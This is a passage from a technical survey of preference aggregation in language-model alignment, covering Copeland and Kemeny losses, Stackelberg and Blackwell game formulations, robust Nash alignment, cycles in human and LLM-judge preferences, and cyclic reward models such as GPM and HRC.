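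*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related result by Xiao and colleagues, that standard RLHF selects the Condorcet winner when a single rater labels each comparison. This is likely because every recorded win rate is then 0 or 1. But a single rater agrees with a 60% majority only 60% of the time, so the fitted reward model may follow the Copeland order of the noisy labels instead of the population's. The argument from total win rates also requires every pair to appear in the data equally often, but in a typical preference dataset each response is compared with only one other.

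An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose a smooth loss that takes individual labels directly. If $\Delta$ is the reward gap between two responses, and $y$ is 1 when the rater prefers the first and −1 otherwise, their soft Copeland loss is

$$-y \tanh\!\big[k\,(\sigma(\Delta/h) - \tfrac12)\big] + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2.$$

The constants $k$ and $h$ control how quickly the first term levels off. Once the gap is large, widening it further brings almost no benefit, so the term approximates a rule that counts wins but not their size. The second term keeps the gaps finite. An and colleagues prove that the best gap for any single pair favours the majority's choice, as it does under Bradley-Terry.

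With more than two responses, however, the loss does not generally produce the Copeland order. Averaging over raters multiplies the first term by $2P - 1$, where $P$ is the first response's win rate, so a large majority still has more influence than a narrow one. As $\lambda$ shrinks and the gaps grow, minimising the loss amounts to finding the ranking that contradicts the smallest total margin. This is the Kemeny rule, another voting method, which An and colleagues treat as a separate case with its own loss. Their limit theorem about Copeland scores counts wins according to the fitted reward, not the raters' majorities, so it does not show that the loss recovers the raters' Copeland order.

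The difference shows up in the five-response matrix if response 5 beats response 1 in 60% of comparisons instead of 97.5%. Response 4 still wins the most contests. But the ranking 1, 4, 2, 3, 5 contradicts only two majorities, with margins of 50 and 20 percentage points, while any ranking that starts with response 4 contradicts majorities whose margins total at least 100 points. With balanced data and a small enough $\lambda$, minimising the soft Copeland loss therefore ranks response 1 first. It still selects a Condorcet winner when there is one, because the Kemeny rule does.

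### Enforcing the requirements on real data

Hollender and Kraiczy try to solve this problem by choosing which responses to compare. They use written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters because many human raters will rarely be unanimous. Under some further assumptions, they prove that a linear reward respects unanimous preferences if the differences between the compared responses' feature vectors all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. Pairwise majority consistency can still fail, and real comparisons are unlikely to be so evenly spread.

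Nasipuri and colleagues enforce the requirements by adding a separate correction to each response's reward, which becomes $\theta \cdot x_c + \varepsilon_c$. A single linear program finds the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous preference and as many majorities as possible. If the majorities contain a cycle, some must be dropped. One way to choose them is to sort the responses by the number of contests they lose, which gives the Copeland order, and drop the majorities that contradict it. Unlike LCPO, the program always has a solution, and it ranks a Condorcet winner first.

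The corrections exist only for responses in the data, so a deployed reward model would have to use $\theta$ alone. A second version of the program therefore adds a charge for each comparison that the linear part gets wrong or gets right by too little. Nasipuri and colleagues tested it on a dataset in which groups of five people each ranked four statements about a topic, using 500 topics at a time. These are the shares of preferences that the linear part reversed:

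| | New method | Linear Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| **Unanimous preferences** | 0.44% | 2.24% |
| **Other majority preferences** | 1.72% | 22.71% |
| **All** | 1.39% | 17.51% |

This is a large improvement, but the figures measure how well each method fits the preferences it was given, which is what the new method optimises. A close fit is also fairly easy with 768 weights and at most 3,000 pairs. The results don't show that the new reward would predict preferences about unseen statements any better.

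### Use with language models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that fine-tunes a large language model directly on a Copeland target. Ge and colleagues' results are theoretical, An and colleagues describe their experiments as synthetic, and Nasipuri and colleagues fitted rewards without training a policy on them.

The closest application chooses a model's instructions and leaves its weights unchanged. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, used D-TS to pick pairs of prompts, had a judge model compare the resulting answers, and kept the prompt with the highest Copeland score. They also generated new prompts from the current leader. Among methods that used no correct answers, theirs was the most accurate on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks. Starting from 50 prompts, D-TS found better prompts faster than random comparisons did on four sets of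 open-ended questions.

The Copeland rule limits the damage from a judge that exaggerates margins, but not from one that often picks the wrong winner. In one of their tests with 20 prompts, D-TS reached the best prompt by the fourth round when the judge was perfect. On a geometry task, their usual judge did little better than chance when two prompts gave different answers, and the leading prompt stayed around sixth to eighth best.

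## Proposals that change the game

In the game that defines the von Neumann winner, two players answer at the same time, the payoff is a single win probability, and both players treat the preference model as correct. Since 2025, researchers have proposed changing each of these features.

### A leader and a follower

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, have two objections to simultaneous play. Each player has to learn against an opponent that keeps changing, which can slow convergence, and the solution is often a mixture, which is a drawback where users need consistent answers. In their game the players take turns. A leader gives a response $y$, and a follower, who sees it, tries to improve on it with a response $y'$. The leader looks for an answer that holds up against the follower's best reply:

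$$\max_\pi \min_\omega \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \omega(\cdot \mid y)}\big[P(y,y')\big] + \tau_F\,\mathrm{KL}(\omega\,\|\,\omega_{\text{ref}})\Big] - \tau_L\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Take the earlier example in which 40% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. A beats B with 65% of the vote, B beats C with 75%, and C beats A with 60%. Without KL penalties, we can solve the game by starting from the follower's best replies:

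| Leader's answer | Follower's best reply | Leader's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | C | 40% |
| **B** | A | 35% |
| **C** | B | 25% |

The leader therefore always answers A, and the follower always replies with C. The von Neumann winner answers A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. The leader is more consistent than the von Neumann winner, since everyone who asks gets A, but 60% of raters prefer C to A. Randomising wouldn't help the leader, because the follower sees the actual answer before replying.

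Unlike a fitted reward, neither solution depends on how often each pair appears in the data, provided the preference model is accurate. Both can be sensitive to the mix of raters. In a cycle like this one, the leader picks the favourite of the largest group. If the groups change from 34%, 33% and 33% to 33%, 34% and 33%, the leader switches from A to B, while the von Neumann winner's probabilities move by at most two percentage points. In the earlier example, the von Neumann winner changed sharply when the first group grew from 49% to 51%, but the leader picks A both times.

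Without penalties, the leader's answer is the Simpson-Kramer winner, which can lose to every other response. In the earlier example with a fourth response, D, the leader would answer D, which loses to the other three.

With penalties, the leader still maximises a scalar. The follower's best reply to $y$ doesn't depend on how often the leader gives $y$, so each response has a fixed score,

$$s(y) = -\tau_F \log \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \omega_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y)}\big[e^{-P(y,y')/\tau_F}\big],$$

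which is a softened version of its worst win rate. The leader's problem is then ordinary RLHF with $s$ as the reward. A cycle causes no contradiction, because $s$ doesn't have to predict who wins each contest. Pásztor and colleagues use this argument to prove that the penalised game has exactly one solution, although the score in their proof leaves out the follower's penalty.

Their training algorithm, StackelbergGDA, uses one network for both roles, so it doesn't need a second model. When the network acts as the follower, its prompt includes the leader's answer and an instruction to improve it. Each step samples one response in each role, compares them, and updates the network, giving the follower's part more weight (five times as much in the main experiments) so that it adapts faster. The convergence theory covers only the average of the policies, and they leave a guarantee for the last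 policy to future work.

The experiments used Qwen2.5 models and a preference model that treats five attributes, such as correctness and verbosity, as five voters. These are the win rates against a model trained with Nash-MD:

| Model size | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5 billion parameters** | 50.3% | 59.4% |
| **1.5 billion** | 37.7% | 51.1% |
| **3 billion** | 36.2% | 49.3% |

At the smallest size, the Nash-MD model did not improve its answers when asked to revise them (49.3%), so the follower's advantage came from its training as well as from having a second attempt. At the larger sizes, that advantage almost disappeared and the leader clearly lost. Pásztor and colleagues reply that weighting the follower differently could probably narrow the gap, and that the 3-billion-parameter leader was still improving when training stopped.

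They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 35.0% as leader and 44.6% as follower, compared with 33.4% for a DPO model that had the same starting point but was trained on different data. But the follower did worse on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. Its accuracy was 61.9%, compared with 71.7% for the leader.

### Several criteria at once

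Both the simultaneous game and the Stackelberg game need a single verdict on each pair. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026; not the INPO team) argue that combining several criteria into one verdict can create cycles, as it did for the earlier rater who weighed accuracy, clarity and brevity. Their method, PROSPER, keeps a separate win probability $P^k$ for each criterion $k$ and scores a policy by the criterion on which it does worst. The criteria can differ between prompts, for example when each prompt has its own checklist.

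This change breaks the minimax theorem. Suppose there are two responses, and every rater finds A more accurate and B clearer. The learner answers A with probability $a$ and its rival with probability $b$. The learner wins $\tfrac12 + (a-b)/2$ of the time on accuracy and $\tfrac12 - (a-b)/2$ on clarity, so its worst result is

$$\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\,|a-b|.$$

If the learner has to choose first, its best option is $a = \tfrac12$. The rival then always plays A or always plays B, and the learner's worst result is 25%. If the rival chooses first, the learner can copy it and get 50%. The order matters here, unlike in an ordinary zero-sum game with mixed strategies, because both players can do badly on their worst criterion at once. The self-play argument also fails, because it relied on one player's loss being the other's gain.

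A Blackwell winner is a policy that does as well as possible when it has to choose first:

$$\max_\pi \min_k \min_{\pi'} P^k(\pi,\pi').$$

The Blackwell winner is named after David Blackwell, who studied games with vector payoffs in 1956. Bhatia and colleagues introduced the concept to preference learning in 2020. When there is only one criterion, the Blackwell winner is the von Neumann winner. A Blackwell winner still exists when there are several criteria, but it may win far less than half the time on some criterion. If each of $m$ criteria has its own unbeatable response, the highest win rate that can be guaranteed on every criterion is $1/(2m)$, or 10% for five criteria.

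Zhang and colleagues worry that such a strong adversary could make every policy look bad, and that training against it would be impractical for a large model. They therefore add a KL penalty, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, that keeps the rival near the reference policy. They call the solution a maximum-entropy Blackwell winner. It can be computed without training a rival at all:

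1. For a given policy and criterion, the worst rival has an exact formula. It gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\exp(-P^k(\pi,y')/\beta)$, which favours the reference responses that the policy finds hardest to beat.
2. Substituting this rival gives the policy's value on that criterion, $-\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[\exp(-P^k(\pi,y')/\beta)]$. Mixing criteria never gives a lower value than the worst single one, so the algorithm calculates the value for each and takes the minimum.
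3. The reward for a response is its win rate against the worst rival on the worst criterion. The algorithm estimates this from samples and updates the policy with the REBEL regression loss.

If the regression is accurate, some policy produced during training gets close to the best possible value, with error shrinking as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The guarantee applies only against rivals near the reference policy, so it is weaker in this respect than the von Neumann winner's.

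Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on prompts with checklists, using a 14-billion-parameter judge. They compared PROSPER with RLCF, an earlier method that combines the checklist scores using weights, and with two simplified versions of PROSPER:

| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 42.4% | 37.1% | 25.3% |
| **RLCF** | 42.5% | 41.4% | 17.2% |
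| **PROSPER with one overall verdict** | 44.2% | 55.3% | 38.2% |
| **PROSPER with the reference policy as the rival** | 47.6% | 51.2% | 33.6% |
| **PROSPER** | 49.2% | 55.4% | 37.6% |

The RLCF row comes from the PROSPER team's reimplementation. The released RLCF model reached 28.1% on the length-controlled measure, which makes PROSPER's lead there about 10 points instead of 20. Keeping the criteria separate helped on Arena-Hard but made little difference on AlpacaEval. The team also used Arena-Hard to decide how much training data to keep, which may inflate PROSPER's result on it. In a repeat with a 3-billion-parameter model, separate criteria helped much more, raising the length-controlled win rate from 7.4% to 20.9%.

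Because only the worst checklist item counts, a trivial or badly judged item could dominate training. Zhang and colleagues respond that their training did not make the models overly conservative, but they don't directly test the effect of a faulty item. The 7-billion-parameter model's average on five tests of other abilities fell only from 72.6% to 71.7%. Judging also takes a lot of compute, since every item needs its own comparisons. Each pass through the data took about 50 hours of judging on 16 GPUs, or 800 GPU-hours, compared with 32 for generating the responses and 24 for training.

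### When the preference model may be wrong

*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the single payoff but does not treat the estimated preferences as the truth. Raters are noisy, and the people who use a model may differ from those who rated its answers. A policy can therefore rely on narrow majorities that a small error would reverse, a problem Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues call "fragile consensus".

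Their adversary chooses both the rival policy $\nu$ and the preference matrix $p$:

$$\max_\pi \min_\nu \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi,\nu;p).$$

Here $J$ is the score from the regularised game, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of preference matrices whose KL divergence from the estimated matrix, summed over all pairs, is at most $\rho$. If the true preferences lie in this set, the solution's true score is at least its worst-case score.

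Suppose there are two responses, A and B, an estimated 52% of raters prefer A, and $\rho = 0.1$. The adversary can move that figure anywhere between about 30% and 74%. Without KL penalties, the von Neumann winner always answers A, which guarantees only a 30% win rate. The robust solution answers A about 54% of the time and B 46%, which guarantees 39%. If the estimate were above about 71%, the adversary couldn't reverse the majority, and the robust solution would always answer A. Robustness can therefore favour mixing responses even when the estimated preferences have a Condorcet winner.

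The robust game is harder to solve because the rival and the matrix affect the win rate jointly. The order of play therefore matters again, and finding the worst case is NP-hard in general. Ahmed and colleagues instead solve an easier game with four players: the policy, its rival, the preference matrix, and a multiplier that penalises the adversary for exceeding its budget. They update all four together with an optimistic gradient method. The value of this game is a lower bound on that of the robust game, apart from a small adjustment that keeps probabilities away from 0 and 1.

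The tightness of the bound depends on the settings. Without a further assumption, the theorem allows a gap of at least $\rho/(4\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the weight of the KL penalty. With $\rho = 0.2$ and $\tau = 0.05$, values used in one of the paper's experiments, this expression equals 1, the whole range of a win rate. The convergence theorem also applies only to the average policy and to short lists of responses.

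Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not verify the guarantees. In 60 small games, each a cycle with one narrow majority and two large ones, robust training raised the worst-case score in every game when the test budget matched the training budget. The average gain was 0.016 for a budget of 0.1 and 0.049 for a budget of 0.4. But policies trained with a budget of 0.4 did worse on average than the non-robust baseline when the test budget was only 0.05 or 0.1.

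For language models, the method adds a trained rival and a component that learns how to distort the preferences. Three judge models compared summaries from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way with those from a Nash-MD model. The robust model won between 57.7% and 73.2% of comparisons in five of the six combinations of judge and distortion budget, and 49.2% in the sixth. This is encouraging because none of the judges took part in training, but nobody checked whether their preferences fell within the budget.

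Someone also has to choose $\rho$. Ahmed and colleagues suggest setting it from the statistical uncertainty in the data, which accounts for sampling error but not for a change in who uses the model. The exact choice may matter less than it seems, because in another of their experiments, on reranking continuations of film reviews, training with a small $\rho$ protected against much larger shifts in preference.

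### More than two players

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) extends INPO's update from one opponent to several. Each update raises the probability of responses with a higher average advantage over the opponents, and the paper claims that the $n$ players converge to a Nash equilibrium. Training against varied opponents could plausibly stop a policy from specialising against one of them.

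However, more players don't necessarily change the target. Suppose that each player's payoff is its average win rate against the others, without KL penalties:

1. In every pair, the two win rates sum to one, so the average payoff over all players is one half.
2. Any player can guarantee at least one half by playing the von Neumann winner. At an equilibrium, every player must therefore get exactly one half.
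3. No response then beats the average of the other players' policies more than half the time, so that average is a von Neumann winner.
4. If there is only one von Neumann winner, these averages are the same whichever player we leave out, so all the players must be using the same policy, the von Neumann winner itself.

In this version, extra players can change how training reaches the solution but not the solution itself. Averaging win rates over several opponents gives the same result as facing one opponent that mixes their policies, so if the opponents are all copies of the current policy, the update is ordinary self-play. If they include earlier policies, the mixture changes more slowly than the latest policy, which may reduce circling, but the developer has to store those policies or their outputs. Zhang and colleagues separately object that the multiplayer game still assumes a single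 criterion.

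## How cyclic real preferences are

The games described so far differ most from reward maximisation when no response beats all the others, so much of their practical value depends on how often preferences form cycles and how large the margins in those cycles are. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A with 51% of the vote each time, a policy that always answers A loses to its strongest rival, C, by 51 to 49, and no other policy could do much better. If each wins with 80%, the same policy loses by 80 to 20.

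### Cycles in people's choices

Tversky's 1969 experiment used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Partly shaded wheels displayed the odds, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay out. Tversky expected people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbours but the better odds when comparing the two extremes, which produces a cycle. He tested eight students, chosen from 18 because a trial session suggested they were prone to this pattern. Each student compared every pair 20 times, and most showed the cycle.

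Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober disputed this reading in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). A person may have a consistent ranking at every moment but not always the same one. Repeated choices then pool several rankings, just as a vote among three raters does. Any consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so however often the person switches between rankings,

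$$P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) \leq 2.$$

Only a total clearly above 2 shows that the person's preferences are themselves intransitive. Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies and concluded that many of the results fit changing but transitive preferences.

The same limit applies to a crowd of consistent raters. The cycle in Condorcet's paradox, in which each response wins two to one, exactly reaches it. The 80% cycle that illustrated circling in self-play and the 75% cycle in the five-response matrix both exceed it, so no mixture of consistent raters could produce them. These two examples therefore exaggerate how strong a cycle disagreement alone can create.

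Standard preference datasets, even large ones, provide almost no direct evidence about cycles. Most compare each response with only one other, so they never compare all three pairs in a set of three responses. Ranked lists, such as those made by the InstructGPT labellers, rule out cycles by design.

Some indirect evidence comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a self-driving car should hit. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted a mixture of rankings to its votes. A ranking that favours saving children and pregnant women accounts for 59% of the comparisons. One that favours saving doctors and executives over them accounts for 26%, and a third ranking accounts for the remaining 15%.

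This is good evidence that people disagree systematically, but not that their pooled preferences cycle. If the people in the 59% always followed their ranking, the majority preference in every pairwise comparison would match it, so there could be no cycle. A cycle is possible only if their choices are noisy enough for the smaller groups to change the majority in some comparisons.

### How often judge models contradict themselves

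Much more evidence exists for language models that act as judges. Their cycles matter in their own right, because most self-play experiments train on their verdicts. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took answers to the AlpacaEval prompts from three models at a time and asked a judge to compare each pair. They showed the judge both orders, queried it twice in each, and averaged the probabilities. These are the shares of prompts on which the three verdicts were not transitive:

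| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| **A well ahead of B, B well ahead of C** | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| **A well ahead of B, B close to C** | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| **A close to B, B well ahead of C** | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| **All close together** | 8.45% | 20.87% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was not much more consistent than chance. GPT-4-Turbo did far better, but its rates are still high enough to matter for training. Five responses to a prompt contain ten triples, so a rate of 4% to 8% implies an average of 0.4 to 0.8 cyclic triples per prompt. Samples from a single policy are probably similar in quality, which suggests the upper end of that range. Both judges date from 2023, and current ones may do better.

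The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over prompts and compared 20 models by their overall win rates, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Smaller inconsistencies with a scalar score remained. For example, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. A scalar score would predict the same 68% for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72% of the time. Because of such differences, the rankings depended on which model served as the common opponent, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank across all 20 choices.

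Xu and colleagues addressed the inconsistency by comparing every model with every other and fitting scalar Bradley-Terry scores to the results. With a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. Inconsistent verdicts therefore justify comparing each model with many opponents, but they do not necessarily require giving up scalar scores.

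### Presentation order and near-ties

Some cycles arise because the judge favours an answer for its position in the prompt. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, more than 96% of prompts had at least one comparison whose winner changed when Xu and colleagues swapped the two answers. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts changed much less often, and its cycles were more common on prompts where one had changed. Averaging over both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer cycles than showing a single random order. But for GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging slightly increased cycles because it left many probabilities close to one half, where a tiny error can reverse the winner.

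Changing the judge's prompt helped less. A checklist of criteria reduced cycles only slightly. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but increased cycles, and allowing it to declare ties increased both.

A simple count of cycles also ignores margins. If A beats B and B beats C with certainty, a 51% win for C over A counts as much as a 100% win. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured how far each win rate is from the one Bradley-Terry predicts from the other two pairs. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were again least consistent when the three models were close in quality. But this measure also penalises transitive verdicts that don't follow Bradley-Terry's logistic formula.

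The measured rate of non-transitivity can vary greatly with the choice of measure. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 67.96% for the judge Qwen2.5-Max, also on AlpacaEval prompts. This figure is the share of responses that belong to a group in which a chain of wins and ties leads from any response to any other. A verdict that changes with the order in which the two responses are presented counts as a tie. If A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C, all three responses are counted, although C never clearly beats A. In an otherwise perfect ranking of seven responses, one tie between the best and the worst would cause all seven to be counted. The 67.96% is therefore not comparable with Xu and colleagues' 4% to 8%.

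### Cycles that remain

Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo still produced some preference cycles on prompts where swapping the order of the answers did not change any of its verdicts. Researchers have to repeat the comparisons to find out whether such cycles are stable.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, separate consistency within one run from stability between runs. For the first they use a coefficient that Kendall and Smith devised to assess human judges. If response $i$ wins $s_i$ of its contests against $n-1$ others, the number of cyclic triples is

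$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{s_i}{2}.$$

Each triple without a cycle has exactly one response that beats the other two, so the sum counts the triples without cycles. The coefficient is $\zeta = 1 - T/T_{\max}$, where $T_{\max}$ is the largest possible number of cyclic triples. In the five-response matrix, the responses win 2, 2, 2, 3 and 1 contests, so $T = 10 - 6 = 4$. Since $T_{\max}$ is 5, $\zeta$ is 0.2. For long lists, $\zeta$ is close to one minus four times the share of cyclic triples, so it is about zero when coin tosses decide the contests.

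$\zeta$ does not measure stability, because a judge that made up a new ranking at random in every run would still have a perfect $\zeta$. A judge could also be stable but inconsistent if it always reported the same cycle. When Pokharel and colleagues had three models prioritise homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment, Llama always had the best $\zeta$, but Qwen's rankings agreed best from one run to the next.

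They also compared these judgments with artificial ones that followed Bradley-Terry exactly. In the artificial data, $\zeta$ rose as the list grew longer. In the real data it levelled off, which suggests that noise around a single score is not the whole explanation. But the rise in the artificial data presumably depends on how far apart the scores are.

Chawla and colleagues tested the single-score explanation. They asked seven open models to compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a car should hit, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They ran each comparison in both orders and with four versions of the prompt.

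If each item has one score and the judge adds independent, identically distributed noise to it, the win rates must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A's win rate against C must be at least as high as the larger of the other two win rates. Chawla and colleagues measured how far win rates fell below this bound on average, and compared that with the shortfall that sampling error would produce if each item had one score.

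The shortfall was significantly too large for every model and task, even when the prompt and presentation order stayed fixed. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. So models from 2026 are still inconsistent in some way that neither prompt wording nor presentation order explains.

However, strong stochastic transitivity is a stricter requirement than the absence of cycles. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. These preferences fail the test, yet they still rank A above B above C, and a scalar reward can reproduce that ranking. Real cycles also fail the test. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete. The test does not show how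 many of the violations are cycles.

The claim that no single score can explain the results is also slightly too strong. The statistical baseline uses gaps between items' average win rates in place of gaps between their scores. Chawla and colleagues justify this substitution only when the scores are fairly close together.

### Faults to remove or information to keep

Yu and colleagues treat non-transitive verdicts as bad training data. Their method ranks the responses in each group linked by cycles by their number of wins, much as the Copeland rule would, and discards every verdict that contradicts the ranking, which leaves about 80% of the data. They trained a smaller judge on the full data and on the filtered data. Filtering cut their measure of non-transitivity from 64.28% to 50.50%, but agreement with human raters rose by only 0.6%. The removed verdicts seem to have done little harm to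 accuracy, or the filter discarded some good verdicts too.

Chawla and colleagues argue instead that a judge may hold several consistent rankings and draw on a different one each time, which is the explanation that Regenwetter and colleagues gave for people. In their model, a comparison first selects ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. With probability $\alpha_k$ the judge then tosses a coin, and otherwise it follows Bradley-Terry with the scores $\theta$ of that ranking:

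$$P(i,j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk})\right].$$

On this view a cycle contains information about which rankings the judge combines, and deleting verdicts to remove it would suppress some of them.

The factual tasks show that several rankings don't necessarily reflect several sets of values. Cities have a definite order by population, so a cycle in comparisons of their populations must be an error. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Triples that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% on average. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion.

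A mixture of several rankings does not account for all the violations either. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture reduced to a single ranking, even though all 28 had shown excess violations in the earlier test. One of the eight is Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas, where the typical excess was 3.3 points.

Preference training needs a judge whose rankings correspond to those of real people. Gemma 4 31B's ranking of whom to sacrifice resembles the largest human component. The smaller and older Gemma 3 12B has two main rankings, and neither matches the human ones. Self-play against a judge like Gemma 3 12B would preserve a diversity of views that no group of people holds. So without human data for comparison, developers have little reason to preserve a judge's cycles.

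### A preference model that can represent cycles

If cycles are a real part of human preferences, a model that can represent them should predict choices better than Bradley-Terry. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, a different team from those behind INPO and PROSPER, built such a model. Their General Preference Model (GPM) works as follows:

1. A language model reads the prompt and one response, and an added layer turns its final internal state into a vector of length 1 with an even number of coordinates.
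2. Another added layer reads only the prompt and gives each pair of coordinates a weight $\lambda$, since different qualities may matter for different prompts.
3. Let $(a_i, b_i)$ be one pair of coordinates for response $i$. The score of $i$ against $j$ is the sum of $\lambda(a_i b_j - b_i a_j)$ over all pairs of coordinates.
4. The logistic function turns this score into the probability that $i$ beats $j$.

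Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the score. This property, called skew-symmetry, guarantees that the two win probabilities for a pair sum to one. Several other preference models lack this guarantee.

With two coordinates, each response is a point on a circle, and its score against another is $\lambda$ times the sine of the angle from the first to the second. If A, B and C are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, each scores $0.866\lambda$ against the next. With $\lambda = 0.8$ the win probability is two thirds, as in Condorcet's paradox. If the vectors need not have length 1, Bradley-Terry is a special case in which response $i$ has the vector $(r_i, 1)$ and the score of $i$ against $j$ is $r_i - r_j$.

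The language model has to run only once per response, as with a scalar reward, and combining two vectors takes almost no compute. The GPM therefore removes most of the extra computation for judging that had been a reason to prefer scalar rewards.

Zhang and colleagues tested the GPM on cycles they built from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses on four qualities, including honesty and helpfulness. They took triples of responses and compared each pair on a different quality, so that the results formed a cycle. The GPM predicted 100% of these comparisons correctly, and Bradley-Terry predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. A scalar reward can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so it cannot exceed 66.7%. This confirms that the GPM can learn cycles, but no rater had expressed these cyclic preferences.

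They then trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. With a 2-billion-parameter base model, Bradley-Terry reached 74.85% accuracy and the best GPM reached 82.29%. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the accuracies were 90.56% and 91.90%. The GPM beat Bradley-Terry at every vector length they tried.

These gains are hard to attribute to cycles. RewardBench tests whether a model can tell a better response from a worse one for each prompt, and a single pair can't form a cycle. The GPM's extra flexibility or its bounded scores may instead have made it easier to train.

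### Separating the ranking from the cycles

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out a weakness of the GPM. With two coordinates, a response can beat only those within the half-circle ahead of it, but the members of a cycle spread around the whole circle. The model therefore can't represent a response that beats every member of a cycle, which is the case where a Condorcet winner exists despite the cycle. Their hybrid reward-cyclic model (HRC) adds an ordinary reward to the score:

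$$s(i,j) = r_i - r_j + c(i,j),$$

where $c(i,j)$ is a GPM score. A large enough reward lets one response beat the whole cycle.

Huang and colleagues also claim that for any fixed number of coordinates, there is a cycle that a GPM cannot represent together with a response that beats it. But their proof fixes the vectors of the cycle's members in advance. A GPM with four coordinates could represent the same cycle using two of them and use the other two for the response that beats it. In their test on constructed data, a GPM with four coordinates learned this pattern more slowly than HRC and ended less accurate, so HRC's advantage seems to be that it learns the pattern more easily.

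The formula relies on the fact that any table of scores splits into a ranking part, which gives each response its average score against all the others, and a remainder that averages to zero for every response. Huang and colleagues call the remainder cyclic, but it measures any departure from Bradley-Terry and can be large even when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose A beats B and B beats C 95% of the time each, and A beats C 82% of the time. On the log-odds scale, these scores are about 3, 3 and 1.5. The ranking part gives 1.5, 1.5 and 3, which leaves a remainder in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by 1.5 each.

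In practice the two parts also overlap. The GPM part contains no ranking information only if the response vectors average to zero. Huang and colleagues found an average of about (0.13, −0.51) in one of their models, which is far from zero for vectors of length 1. They acknowledge that the GPM part may carry some of the ranking.

Their main comparison used RewardBench 2, a harder test in which a model usually has to pick the best of four responses. The average accuracies, with the best setting for each method, were:

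| Base model | Bradley-Terry | GPM | HRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma, 2 billion parameters** | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| **Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters** | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

The GPM's lead over Bradley-Terry has almost disappeared. HRC leads by 1.7 points with the smaller base model and 0.85 with the larger. Changes to the training recipe had effects of similar size. For example, removing the limit on vector length lowered the larger HRC model's accuracy by about one point in one configuration and raised it by 0.6 in another.

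Huang and colleagues emphasize the part of the test where several answers are equally correct. On that part, the larger HRC model scored 74.51% and both rivals scored 73.53%. All the scores there are multiples of 1/102, so the lead is one item.

The mixture of rankings is another alternative to a single score. Chawla and colleagues tested it by withholding all comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting them from the rest. The mixture did as well as or better than Bradley-Terry in most combinations of model and task. Its gains were largest for the car dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. However, language models made these choices, and a mixture can improve predictions even when there is no majority cycle.

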